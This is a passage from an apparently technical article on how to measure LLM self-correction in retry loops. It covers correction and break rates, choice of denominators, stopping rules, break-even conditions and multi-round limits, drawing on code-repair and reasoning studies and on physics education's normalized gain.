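| Llama 4 Scout | 75.6% (5) | 57.5% (4) | 89.6% (6) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% (6) | 63.6% (2) | 90.2% (5) |
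| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.1% (7) | 29.6% (7) | 76.8% (7) |

Qwen3 has the best first-attempt accuracy but the second-lowest correction rate, and Pro is almost the reverse. Qwen3 still has higher final accuracy than Pro, because Pro's higher correction rate doesn't make up for its 24 extra initial failures. Qwen3 leaves 12 of its 20 initial failures unsolved, and Pro leaves 16 of its 44. Some of Pro's initial failures were extraction errors. To match Qwen3's final accuracy, Pro would have had to repair 32 of its 44 failures, or 72.7%, the same as Flash's correction rate. Flash has the highest final accuracy because it combines that high rate with few initial failures.

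Arimbur writes that the repair rate rises with a model's capability. In this table, that depends on how capability is measured. The correction rate's rank correlation with first-attempt accuracy is exactly zero. Its rank correlation with final accuracy is about 0.5, partly because final accuracy includes repairs. Seven models are too few to tell whether the claim holds.

The ranking also depends on K. After one retry, Pro has repaired 16 of 44 failures (36.4%) and is fourth, behind Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and Scout. It reaches second place only after later retries, so any report of C_K should state the value of K.

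Arimbur reports accuracies but not repair counts for the 257 MBPP problems, so the correction rates here are calculated with the formula. All seven models gained more points on MBPP than on HumanEval. Arimbur suggests that the models had more room to improve because they failed more problems at first, and that the errors may have been easier to diagnose. The correction rate helps separate these two explanations. Qwen3's rose from 40% on HumanEval to 60% on MBPP, so it repaired a larger share of its failures. Scout's gain grew from 14.0 to 17.9 points, but its correction rate fell from 57.5% to about 52%, so the larger gain came entirely from having more failures to repair.

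### The same repairs under different denominators

Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each repaired 16 problems on HumanEval. Three common ways of reporting these repairs each lead to a different conclusion about which model did better.

| Measure | Divides the 16 repairs by | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | All 164 problems | 9.8 points | 9.8 points |
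| Relative rise in accuracy | Problems solved at once | 14.5% | 11.3% |
| Correction rate | Initial failures | 29.6% | 72.7% |

The relative rise is the least useful of these measures for judging repair, because it grows when the first attempts get worse. The 871.4% increase that Kiecker and colleagues report is a relative rise.

Many papers on self-correction report repairs as a share of all problems, often under a name that sounds like a correction rate. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Gemini models to revise their own answers without feedback, a method they call SCoRe. They report accuracy on the first and second attempts, the difference between the two, the share of all problems that go from wrong to right, and the share that go from right to wrong. These are the results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on 500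 problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions, with the correction rate added:

| | Before training | After SCoRe |
|---|---|---|
| First-attempt accuracy | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Wrong to right, share of all problems | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Correction rate | 9.7% | 14.5% |
| Right to wrong, share of all problems | 15.8% | 1.4% |
| Second-attempt accuracy | 41.4% | 64.4% |

Repairs rose by about a quarter as a share of all problems, but the correction rate rose by about half because the trained model also made fewer initial mistakes.

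The much bigger number in the abstract, a 15.6% improvement in self-correction, is the change in the second attempt's net effect on accuracy, from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 4.4. Only 1.2 of the 15.6 points come from extra repairs. The other 14.4 come from right answers that the model no longer changes to wrong ones, which is valuable but isn't correction.

One sentence in the results mixes two denominators. It gives 14.5% as the rate at which the model fixes wrong answers, compared with 9.5% for the untrained model (the table implies 9.7%), and describes a drop from 15.8% to 1.4% in the proportion of right answers the model changes. But those last two figures are shares of all problems. As shares of the answers that were right at first, they are 30.0% and 2.3%.

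*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) also divides by all questions. Its method generates several solutions to each question, revises them over several rounds and takes a majority vote. "Recovery" is the share of all questions on which the vote goes from wrong to right in one round, "regression" is the share on which it goes from right to wrong, and the change in accuracy is recovery minus regression. This makes it easy to see where a change in accuracy came from, but readers can't work out what share of wrong votes was corrected unless they also know the accuracy before the round. A recovery of 5% means that 10% of wrong votes were corrected if half the votes were wrong before the round, but 50% if only a tenth were.

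When a system retries only some answers, the reported gain also depends on which answers are counted. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models checks 1,920 written solutions for defects and flags 877, which a model then retries. With detailed feedback, the number of right answers among the flagged solutions rose from 505 to 668, a net gain of 163. Accuracy rose by 18.6 points on the flagged solutions (from 57.6% to 76.2%) and by 8.5 points on all 1,920 (from 80.0% to 88.5%). The net gain equals 42% of the 384 solutions that were wrong at the start. The correction rate is at least that high, because the retries could also spoil some of the 505 flagged solutions that were already right, and 163 is the gain after those losses.

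### Reporting the number of failures

A correction rate of 100% can mean that a model repaired 50 failures out of 50 or one out of one. *MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports an *applicability rate*. In its experiments, an AI agent steers a simulated robot and has to work out the colour of the robot's body, which it can see only in a mirror. An episode counts as an initial failure if the agent names a wrong colour before it first sees the mirror. The correction rate is the share of these episodes in which the agent names the right colour afterwards. The applicability rate is the share of all episodes that are initial failures. In an ordinary retry loop, the applicability rate is F/N, or 1 − A_0.

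Each model had 21 episodes per condition, so the counts can be calculated from the published rates. In one condition the agent can rely only on the mirror, and in another its instructions also name a false colour.

| Model | Mirror only | Mirror and false instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 1 (100%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 3 (100%) | 1 of 8 (12%) |
| GPT 5.1 | 0 of 1 (0%) | 6 of 12 (50%) |
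| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No failures | 8 of 10 (80%) |

With only the mirror, Flash has a correction rate of 100% and GPT 5.1 has a rate of 0%, but each rate comes from a single episode. The published standard errors don't reflect this, because the usual formula gives zero when all outcomes are the same. Flash's rate is reported as 1.00 ± 0.00 both in this condition and in the other, where it had eleven episodes.

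When F is zero, the rate is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Ziliotto and colleagues rightly print a dash in this case. Printing 0% would rank a model with no failures equal to one that repairs none of its failures, and 100% would credit it with repairs it never made. Averages over several tasks should also leave out the tasks without failures and state how many were left out.

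When F is small, the count should appear beside the percentage, preferably with a confidence interval. One HumanEval problem changes accuracy by 0.6 points, but it changes Qwen3's correction rate by 5 points because Qwen3 failed only 20 problems. Arimbur advises caution with accuracy differences smaller than about three problems, and three problems would change Qwen3's correction rate by 15 points. The rate can also vary between runs. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B repaired 13 of 28 failures (46%) after two retries. When Arimbur repeated the run with the same repair prompt, it repaired 11 of 31 (35%).

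The remedy is to collect more failures by using more problems or harder ones. A model with 95% first-attempt accuracy needs about 1,000 problems to produce 50 failures. Fewer are needed if the problems are harder, but the correction rate then describes repair on hard problems and may not apply to the original set.

### The same formula in physics education

Physics teachers know this formula as the *normalized gain*. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, wanted to compare introductory mechanics courses whose students started with different amounts of knowledge. Each class took a test before and after the course, and Hake divided the average rise by the largest rise possible:

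g = (post − pre) / (100% − pre)

Hake's normalized gain, g, equals the correction rate of a loop that stops at the first accepted answer if first-attempt accuracy is used as the score before instruction and final accuracy as the score after. In Hake's data from 62 courses with 6,542 students, g averaged 0.23 in traditional courses and 0.48 in courses built around discussion and immediate feedback.

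Hake argued for the measure because it hardly depended on where a class started. Across the 62 courses, the measure's correlation with the first test score was +0.02. The rise in points had a correlation of −0.49 with the first score, as expected, since classes that start high have less room to improve. The final score had a correlation of +0.55 with the first, because classes that start high also tend to finish high.

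Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016) later disputed this in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*. They studied 4,551 students in 89 courses and found that normalized gain favours groups with high first scores. They compared it with Cohen's d, which divides the rise by the spread of the students' scores. The two measures can disagree. A class that goes from 30% to 40% has a normalized gain of 0.14, and one that goes from 70% to 80% has 0.33, although both rose by ten points. Whether that is unfair depends on whether ten points are harder to gain near the top.

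The choice of measure can change a study's conclusion. Nissen and colleagues cite work by Willoughby and Metz in which men learned more than women according to normalized gain, while other gain measures, course grades and exams showed no difference. The evidence on whether normalized gain is biased is mixed. Some studies found that it favours students with high first scores, one found the opposite, and a later meta-analysis, described by McKagan, Sayre and Madsen (2016) in *Normalized gain*, found no link between normalized gain and first score.

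In 2020, Coletta and Steinert replied to Nissen and colleagues that the apparent bias comes from leaving student ability out of the analysis. They still recommend normalized gain, but only alongside a measure of ability such as a reasoning test, because ability may affect the gain more than the teaching does. So even its defenders don't think a higher normalized gain is enough to show better teaching, and the same caution applies to a higher correction rate.

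*Beyond Normalized Gain* (Christman, Miller and Stewart, 2024) proposes reporting methods that show how students with different levels of preparation fared. A similar report on a retry loop would give the correction rate separately for easy and hard problems.

McKagan and colleagues list two more objections to normalized gain. It ignores students who do worse on the second test, which matters less for a loop that stops at the first accepted answer, since it has no such losses. It also leaves out students who drop the course, so if mostly weak students drop out, the class looks better than it was. Deleting crashed runs inflates a correction rate in the same way.

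They also point out that researchers calculate a class's gain either from the class averages or by averaging each student's gain, often without saying which. Combining correction rates from several benchmarks involves the same choice. Qwen3 repaired 8 of 20 failures on HumanEval and, judging by its accuracies, 45 of 75 on MBPP. The average of the two rates is 50%, and the pooled rate is 53 of 95, or 56%. The pooled rate weights every failure equally, so MBPP dominates it, while the average weights the benchmarks equally, so each HumanEval failure counts almost four times as much as one from MBPP.

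## Deciding when a run stops, and counting the answers that revision breaks

A reader can calculate the correction rate from first-attempt and final accuracy only if revision never turns a right answer into a wrong one. Whether revision can do this depends on the rule for stopping a run.

### Three ways to end a run

A run can stop when the grader finds the first right answer, when the model accepts its own answer, or after the model has revised every answer a fixed number of times, whether the answer was right or not.

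| What ends the run | Can a problem be solved at some point but wrong at the end? | What the correction rate counts |
|---|---|---|
| The grader accepts an answer | No | Initial failures solved on any retry, which are also right at the end |
| The model is satisfied | Yes, if the model doubts a right answer and replaces it | Initial failures whose last answer is right |
| The fixed number of revisions is used up | Yes, because the model has to revise right answers too | Initial failures whose last answer is right |

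Without a grader in the loop, the last answer counts because it is the one the user gets. Suppose a model fails 40 problems and then revises each answer three times. It reaches a right answer at some point on 24 problems, but on six of them a later revision leaves the final answer wrong. The correction rate is 45% (18 of 40). The share solved at some point is 60%, but a user would need a grader to pick out the right version to benefit from the extra 15 points. If the log has a verdict for every attempt, the experimenter can report both figures.

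Letting the grader stop the run is fair when users will have the same grader, as a programmer with a test suite does. People who ask a model to solve a maths problem usually don't have the answer, so they can't check each attempt against a key.

### Gains that vanish without the answer key

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much the stopping rule can matter. They noted that the published gains of two methods, RCI and Reflexion, on reasoning tasks came from loops that used the answer key to decide when to stop. In their own test, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and used the review to answer again, for up to two rounds. They compared runs in which the answer key stopped the loop at a correct answer with runs in which the model had no key and decided for itself whether to keep its answer.

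The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, on CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and on HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts).

| Model and question set | First answer | With the answer key | Without it, after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
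| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose in all six cases with the key and fell in all six without it. Some of the differences are small, and GPT-4 answered only 200 questions per set, or 100 for HotpotQA. But two other models also lost accuracy without the key. One of them, Llama 2, fell from 62.0% to 36.5% on GSM8K. Huang and colleagues tested both models with three wordings of the request to review the answer, and accuracy ended below where it started with all three.

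With the answer key, an answer could change only if it was wrong. Without it, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems, and when it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. They suggest that on CommonsenseQA, where the wrong options often look plausible, asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another option.

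A fall in accuracy doesn't show how many wrong answers the model repaired. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) re-examines GPT-4's results on GSM8K, where the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 of 200 after one round without the answer key. GPT-4 could have repaired none of the nine wrong answers and broken eight right ones, or repaired all nine and broken 17, so its correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. With the key, no right answer could change, so the rise from 191 to 195 means GPT-4 repaired four of the nine (44%). The experiment therefore shows that, without the key, GPT-4 broke more answers than it repaired, but not that it repaired fewer than it did with the key.

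### The break rate and the break-even point

To tell these cases apart, one needs a second rate. The *break rate*, b, is the share of initially correct answers that later revision makes wrong. If c is the correction rate after one round of revision, accuracy after that round is

A_1 = A_0(1 − b) + (1 − A_0)c

The first term is the right answers that survive, and the second is the wrong answers that the model repairs. Subtracting A_0 from both sides gives the change in accuracy:

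A_1 − A_0 = (1 − A_0)c − A_0 × b

Revision raises accuracy if the repairs outnumber the breakages, so that (1 − A_0)c is greater than A_0 × b. Dividing by 1 − A_0 gives the break-even condition:

c > b × A_0 / (1 − A_0)

The factor A_0 / (1 − A_0) is the number of right first answers for every wrong one. It is 1 at an accuracy of 50%, 3 at 75% and 19 at 95%. A model that starts at 95% therefore needs a correction rate 19 times its break rate to keep its accuracy from falling. It loses accuracy if it breaks more than about 5.3% of its right answers, even if it repairs every failure. Reitich points out that the same two rates can raise accuracy on a moderately hard set of problems and lower it on an easy one.

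A model with a high correction rate can still lose accuracy when it revises, as GPT-4 Turbo did on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. Yang and colleagues measured a correction rate of 49.6% and a break rate of 11.6%. For every 1,000 questions, the model got 843 right and 157 wrong on the first attempt. Revision repaired about 78 of the wrong answers and broke about 98 of the right ones, so accuracy fell from 84.3% to 82.3%. GPT-4 Turbo would have needed a correction rate of about 62% to break even. Llama3-8B-Instruct corrected only 13.1% of its wrong answers on the same questions, but it broke only 5.1% of its right ones and started from a lower accuracy. It repaired about 50 answers per 1,000 questions and broke about 32, so its accuracy rose from 62.2% to 64.0%.

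Both rates depend on what the model is shown when it revises. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model answered 500 arithmetic problems, then answered them again with another model's worked solutions in view. When given Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 repaired 32 of its 81 wrong answers (39.5%) but broke 114 of its 419 right ones (27.2%), and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When given Llama 3.2's solutions, Mistral repaired 263 of its 327 wrong answers (80.4%) and broke 10 of its 173 right ones (5.8%), and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

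Extra help can also make a model more likely to break programs that already work. Reitich asked Llama 3.2 to revise 357 of its own Python programs that had passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them (7.8%). When the request also included material from Mistral, it broke 100 (28.0%).

An experimenter can use the break-even condition to decide whether to revise at all. Reitich estimated the two rates for Llama with Mistral's solutions on two sets of problems and used them to predict the effect of revision on a third. The predicted effect was a loss at every difficulty level. Averaged over three such tests, leaving the answers alone kept accuracy at 84.9%, while revising them all would have lowered it to 64.9%. Measuring the rates requires problems with known answers that resemble the ones the model will face.

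### What happens over several rounds

In this notation, Yang and colleagues' Critique Score is c and their Confidence Level is 1 − b. (Reitich mentions another pair of names, the "Error Correction Rate" and "Error Introduction Rate", which Liu and Meng defined independently in 2026.)

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* extends the one-round formula to many rounds by assuming that b and c stay the same throughout. Accuracy after round t then follows from accuracy after the round before:

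A_t = A_{t−1}(1 − b) + (1 − A_{t−1})c = c + (1 − b − c)A_{t−1}

If accuracy settles at some level L, another round must leave it unchanged, so L = c + (1 − b − c)L. Solving for L gives the limit:

L = c / (b + c)

Subtracting L from both sides of the formula for A_t shows how fast accuracy gets there:

A_t − L = (1 − b − c)(A_{t−1} − L)

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by the same factor, α = 1 − b − c, which is also the Confidence Level minus the Critique Score. After t rounds, accuracy is

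A_t = L − α^t (L − A_0)

The limit L depends only on b and c, so a model approaches the same accuracy regardless of its first-attempt accuracy. Revision raises accuracy if first-attempt accuracy is below L and lowers it if above, which is equivalent to the break-even condition. The closer α is to zero, the faster accuracy approaches L.

On GSM8K, Llama3-8B-Instruct has a break rate of 8.3% and a correction rate of 44.9%. Its accuracy limit is 84.4% and its α is 0.47, so each round closes a little over half of the remaining gap to the limit. Starting from 71.0%, its accuracy should reach 78.1% after one round and 81.5% after two. Deepseek-7B-Chat rarely switches between correct and incorrect answers, with a break rate of 4.1% and a correction rate of 5.6%. Its α is 0.90 and its limit is 57.7%, so its accuracy should fall slowly from 61.2%.

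When the grader stops each run at the first right answer, b is zero and L is 100%. The formula then becomes

A_t = 1 − (1 − c)^t (1 − A_0)

Real loops solve fewer problems than this predicts, because the repair rate tends to drop from one round to the next. If the rate stayed constant, the model would eventually solve everything.

The paper tests the theory by estimating b and c from a single round and comparing the predicted curve with five actual rounds, for eight models and eight sets of tasks without outside feedback. The two curves were close. When the experimenters set Llama3-8B's initial accuracy to values from 0% to 100% by choosing its first answers, its accuracy converged to the same final value each time.

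The curve also requires α to be positive, meaning the model is more likely to answer correctly after a right answer than after a wrong one. Accuracy then moves steadily in one direction. In Huang and colleagues' results for GPT-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, accuracy instead fell from 75.8% to 38.1% in the first round and rose to 41.8% in the second. A model that tends to switch answers whenever asked to look for problems could produce this pattern.

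The wording of the request affects both rates. Yang and colleagues compared three prompts on Llama3-8B-Instruct and averaged the results over GSM8K, MMLU and BoolQ (a set of yes-or-no questions). The last column applies the formula for L to these averages, so it is only a rough guide.

| Prompt for the revision | Correction rate | Break rate | Accuracy above which revision hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
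| Encourages confidence in the answer | 14.6% | 3.8% | 79% |
| Asks the question again | 29.3% | 9.1% | 76% |
| Encourages criticism of the answer | 48.7% | 32.2% | 60% |

An experimenter who reported only correction rates would pick the prompt that starts doing harm at the lowest accuracy, because its correction rate is by far the highest.

### When the model decides for itself

Later work has partly overturned the finding that models lose accuracy when they correct themselves without an answer key. Training a model to correct itself can avoid the loss. Kumar and colleagues did this with SCoRe, which worked mainly by lowering the break rate. Yang and colleagues trained models on examples that paired each question with a right or wrong first answer, and both the correction rate and the break rate improved compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

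In *S²R*, Ma and colleagues trained models to solve a problem, write a check of the solution, and solve the problem again if they judge the solution wrong. The run ends when the model judges its solution right. Reinforcement learning raised the Incorrect to Correct Rate, which is the correction rate of the full run, and lowered the Correct to Incorrect Rate, which is its break rate.

In a loop like this, the quality of the check limits both rates. The model can't repair a wrong first answer that it accepts, and it may break a right one that it rejects. Ma and colleagues compared two kinds of check on 500 competition maths problems. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B checked its answers by solving the problem again, it recognised 91.2% of right first answers but only 56.7% of wrong ones, so its correction rate could not exceed 56.7%. When it checked them without solving the problem again, it recognised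 68.0% of wrong answers but only 82.8% of right ones. This raises the highest possible correction rate but puts about twice as many right answers at risk. Ma and colleagues used the second kind of check in training because its verdicts were more balanced.

Another way to avoid the loss is to give the model something it can check more reliably. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translate reasoning problems into answer set programming, a logic language that a solver can run. Average accuracy was 54.6% without revision and 78.0% with it. The net gain equals about half of the initial errors, so the overall correction rate must be at least that high. The revision loop still sometimes accepted wrong programs, and the paper reports how often for each model.

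Whether a correction method is worth using depends on the model's first-attempt accuracy, so Tie and colleagues' overall rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are not enough to judge by, even though they look good. The table combines their rates for each question set with Claude's accuracy on that set to estimate the change in accuracy. CoVe relies on the model's own checks, and RARR searches the web.

| Question set | Claude's first-attempt accuracy | CoVe: correction / break rate | Expected change | RARR: correction / break rate | Expected change |
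|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 32.3% | 31.6% / 8.1% | +19 points | 30.7% / 5.5% | +19 points |
| AQUA (maths) | 81.3% | 36.0% / 8.0% | +0.2 points | 49.3% / 4.3% | +6 points |
| HotpotQA | 88.3% | 52.1% / 6.7% | +0.2 points | 51.3% / 4.5% | +2 points |

CoVe has its highest correction rate on HotpotQA, where it should gain almost nothing, and its lowest on GPQA, where it should gain the most. These expected gains are rough estimates. Tie and colleagues measured the correction rates on a pool of answers that apparently came from several models, so Claude's own answers may be easier or harder to repair.

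Models that simply review their own work still often lose accuracy. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, on 1,025 text-only materials science problems from college textbooks. Each model answered, looked for problems in its answer and revised it. Revision made 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right, and four of the five models ended with lower accuracy than under ordinary prompting. Judging by the published accuracies, the models had about 3,450 right and 1,675 wrong first answers, which gives a break rate of about 10% and a correction rate of about 14%. The correction rate would have had to be about 20% for revision to fix as many answers as it broke.

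In 69.6% of the breakages, the model wrongly found a fault in its answer. Others came from needless changes to rounding (8.7%) or new calculation errors (6.9%). Among the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the model most often repeated the same answer (56.1%). Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy problems, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. One would expect this order from the break-even condition, since easy problems leave more right answers to break and fewer wrong ones to repair.

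A loop can also keep earlier answers and go back to them. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats self-correction as a control problem, like keeping a room at a steady temperature. It uses a judge that decides when the answer has settled and can restore an earlier version, which helps only if the judge can identify the better version. It measures accuracy and how often corrections overshoot or oscillate.

### The same loop with and without early stopping

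McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, measured the effect of early stopping in code generation. The experiments ran models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on a laptop. One model writes a program, the computer runs it against the tests, and the same model or a second one revises it up to three times. With early stopping, the run ends as soon as a program passes. Without it, the model revises every program, including those that already pass.

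These are the results with early stopping on HumanEval's 164 problems, with the correction rate added:

| Models in the loop | Solved at once | Solved after 1 / 2 / 3 retries | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B writes, Llama 3.2 3B repairs | 69 | 91 / 98 / 99 | 31.6% (30 of 95) |
| Llama 3.2 3B does both | 76 | 90 / 92 / 93 | 19.3% (17 of 88) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B writes, Llama 3.2 3B analyses the error and repairs | 78 | 96 / 100 / 102 | 27.9% (24 of 86) |
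| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B does both | 132 | 136 / 136 / 136 | 12.5% (4 of 32) |

Without early stopping, the same loops did harm:

| Models in the loop | Repairs minus breakages in round 1 / 2 / 3 | Initially right programs broken |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B writes, Llama 3.2 3B repairs | −6 / −7 / −22 | 43 of 69 (62%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B does both | −7 / −9 / −13 | 33 of 76 (43%) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B writes, Llama 3.2 3B analyses the error and repairs | −10 / −14 / −14 | 45 of 78 (58%) |
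| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B does both | −7 / −10 / 0 | 19 of 132 (14%) |

If the net changes add up over the rounds, the loop in the first row ends with 34 problems solved without early stopping, compared with 99 with it. Even with early stopping, every loop broke more programs than it repaired. The loop in the first row broke 43 and repaired 30, and the coder model's loop broke 19 and repaired 4. McAndrews writes that every round without early stopping produced a net loss, which is true except for the coder model's third round, where repairs and breakages were equal.

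The coder model has the lowest correction rate and the lowest break rate. It also solves far more problems than the others, so ranking by correction rate alone would put the best loop last.

All the figures in the two tables come from single runs. McAndrews also ran each loop with early stopping five times, and the number of solved problems varied with a standard deviation of about three. A net loss of six or seven problems in one round could therefore be partly due to chance. The break rates of the three general-purpose loops are too high for chance to explain. They may still overstate how often a model would break working code in normal use, because the repair step is designed for failed code with an error message, and passing code doesn't produce one.

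### Models that keep fixing correct code

Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, studied what happens when a model repeatedly looks for bugs in the same program without running it. They took 40 human-written C++ programs, some of them correct, for each of 20 competitive programming problems. In each round, the model saw only the current version and either rewrote the whole file or fixed just the most important bug. Hidden tests checked whether each version worked, but the model never learned the result.

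The table shows how often one revision repaired a wrong program or broke a right one when the models always chose their most likely output. The repair figures come from runs that started with a wrong program, and the break figures come from runs that started with a right one.

| Model and type of edit | Wrong program becomes right | Right program becomes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one fix at a time | 2.3% | 29.3% |
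| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whole file | 10.1% | 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one fix at a time | 0.4% | 42.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whole file | 1.9% | 9.9% |

These figures cover every revision in a run, so they aren't correction and break rates for whole runs. Whole-file edits did less damage, and some results went against the general pattern. When Gemini rewrote whole files in runs that started with a wrong program, it repaired 10.1% of wrong versions per revision and broke 7.3% of right ones. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model can often produce one correct version of a program, which it writes when it can replace the whole file, but that it makes mistakes when it has to make small changes to someone else's solution.

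The results also count against the assumption that b and c are constant, which implies that a wrong program is equally easy to repair whatever its history. With one fix at a time, Gemini repaired 6.2% of wrong versions per revision in runs that had started with a right program, compared with 2.3% in runs that had started with a wrong one. For Qwen the figures were 4.1% and 0.4%. A program that the model has just broken is probably closer to working than one that never worked, so the multi-round curve may mislead when a set of problems mixes the two.

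Many runs never settled because the model kept making a change, undoing it and making it again. One-fix edits produced far more of these cycles than whole-file edits. In some cycles the program alternated between right and wrong, so whether it counts as solved depends only on the round at which the experimenter stops.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also found a pattern in Qwen's internal activity that distinguishes programs the model treats as buggy from those it treats as clean. Adding or subtracting this pattern while the model worked changed how readily it made edits. Subtracting it stopped the edits altogether, so the model broke no correct programs but also repaired none of the wrong ones.

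## Setting the attempt limit and handling runs of unequal length

When the grader ends each run at the first right answer, another retry can add repairs but can't undo any, so C_K never falls as K grows.

Comparing correction rates measured with different retry limits is misleading. In Arimbur's HumanEval runs, Llama 3.3 70B had a higher correction rate than Llama 4 Maverick at every shared limit, for example 46.4% to 42.9% after two retries. Comparing Llama 3.3's rate after two retries with Maverick's 52.4% after four would make Maverick look better.

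Papers also differ in whether the limit includes the first answer. Zhang and Kothari (2026), in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, gave four models up to ten iterations on exercises from LeetCode, a programming practice website. They count the first answer as an iteration, so K is nine. Kiecker and colleagues also set a limit of ten but count only repairs, so K is ten.

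### The correction curve

The simplest remedy is to report the whole *correction curve*, C_1 through C_K, so that readers can compare two models at any limit both curves cover. This takes no extra runs, because a run with a limit of four already contains the results for limits of one, two and three. The exception is a model that knows how many retries it has left, since it might work differently under a shorter limit.

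A curve also lets readers check the headline rate. *Evaluating Self-Correcting Vision Agents Through Quantitative and Qualitative Metrics* (Dixit, 2026) tested an agent that edits photographs on request, for example by blurring the smallest object. A second copy of the model checks the result, and the agent gets up to five attempts. The share of all tasks solved rose from about 62% on the first attempt to 70% on the second, 75% on the third and 79% on the fifth. The formula that links the two accuracies gives correction rates of 21% after one retry, 34% after two and 45% after four.

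Yet Dixit reports correction rates of only 25% to 33% for the ten kinds of task. The overall rate is a weighted average of these ten, so it should fall in the same range, and only the curve shows that it doesn't. The two results probably come from different sets of runs or different ways of counting.

### The repair rate on each retry

The curve shows how many failures the model has repaired so far. The *per-retry repair rate*, r_k, shows how well each retry works. It is the share of problems still unsolved and still running that the model solves on retry k. (KOR-Bench uses the name "correction rate" for this quantity.)

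The two are closely linked. After the first retry, a share 1 − r_1 of the initial failures remains unsolved. The second retry leaves a share 1 − r_2 of those, and so on. The share that is still unsolved after K retries is the product of these factors, and the correction rate is the rest:

C_K = 1 − (1 − r_1)(1 − r_2) … (1 − r_K)

Llama 3.3 70B failed 28 HumanEval problems on the first attempt, and its retries went as follows.

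| Retry | Unsolved before it | Solved on it | Per-retry repair rate | Correction rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 11 | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| 2 | 17 | 2 | 11.8% | 46.4% |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 20.0% | 57.1% |
| 4 | 12 | 1 | 8.3% | 60.7% |

The formula gives 1 − (17/28)(15/17)(12/15)(11/12), which simplifies to 1 − 11/28, or 60.7%. If the model had kept up its first-retry rate of 39.3%, it would have repaired 1 − (17/28)^4 of its failures, or 86%, which is 24 problems instead of the 17 it did repair.

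The rise from 11.8% to 20.0% on the third retry reflects only one more repaired problem (three instead of two), so it means nothing by itself. Pooling the 229 initial failures from all seven of Arimbur's models gives steadier per-retry repair rates of 34%, 14%, 12% and 4%.

### Why later retries repair less

The correction rate would fall over a run even if the model's ability to repair stayed the same, because the easier problems get fixed in the early retries and only the harder ones remain. A falling rate could also mean that the model gets worse at repair as the run goes on, perhaps because old mistakes fill up its prompt.

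Statisticians know this effect from studies of death, divorce and machine failure. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe a population of two groups, each with a constant risk. In one example, 80% of the population has a risk of 0.06 per unit of time and the rest has a risk of 0.01. The overall risk starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01 as the high-risk group dies out, although no individual's risk changes. They apply this to released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could be because each prisoner's risk falls, or because there are two groups, "the reformed and the incorrigible", each with a steady risk.

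The same thing happens in a retry loop with 100 initial failures, if the model has a 50% chance of repairing 64 of them on any retry and no chance of repairing the other 36:

| Retry | Repairable problems left | Hopeless problems left | Solved | Per-retry repair rate | Correction rate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 36 | 32 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 32 | 36 | 16 | 24% | 48% |
| 3 | 16 | 36 | 8 | 15% | 56% |
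| 4 | 8 | 36 | 4 | 9% | 60% |

The correction rate ends up close to Llama 3.3's, and no limit could raise it above 64%.

The overall rate can fall even as the model gets better at repairing each problem. Vaupel and Yashin give the example of oil exploration, where finding a given amount of oil took increasing effort over a century. Geologists may have become steadily more skilled, but they had already found the big, easy fields.

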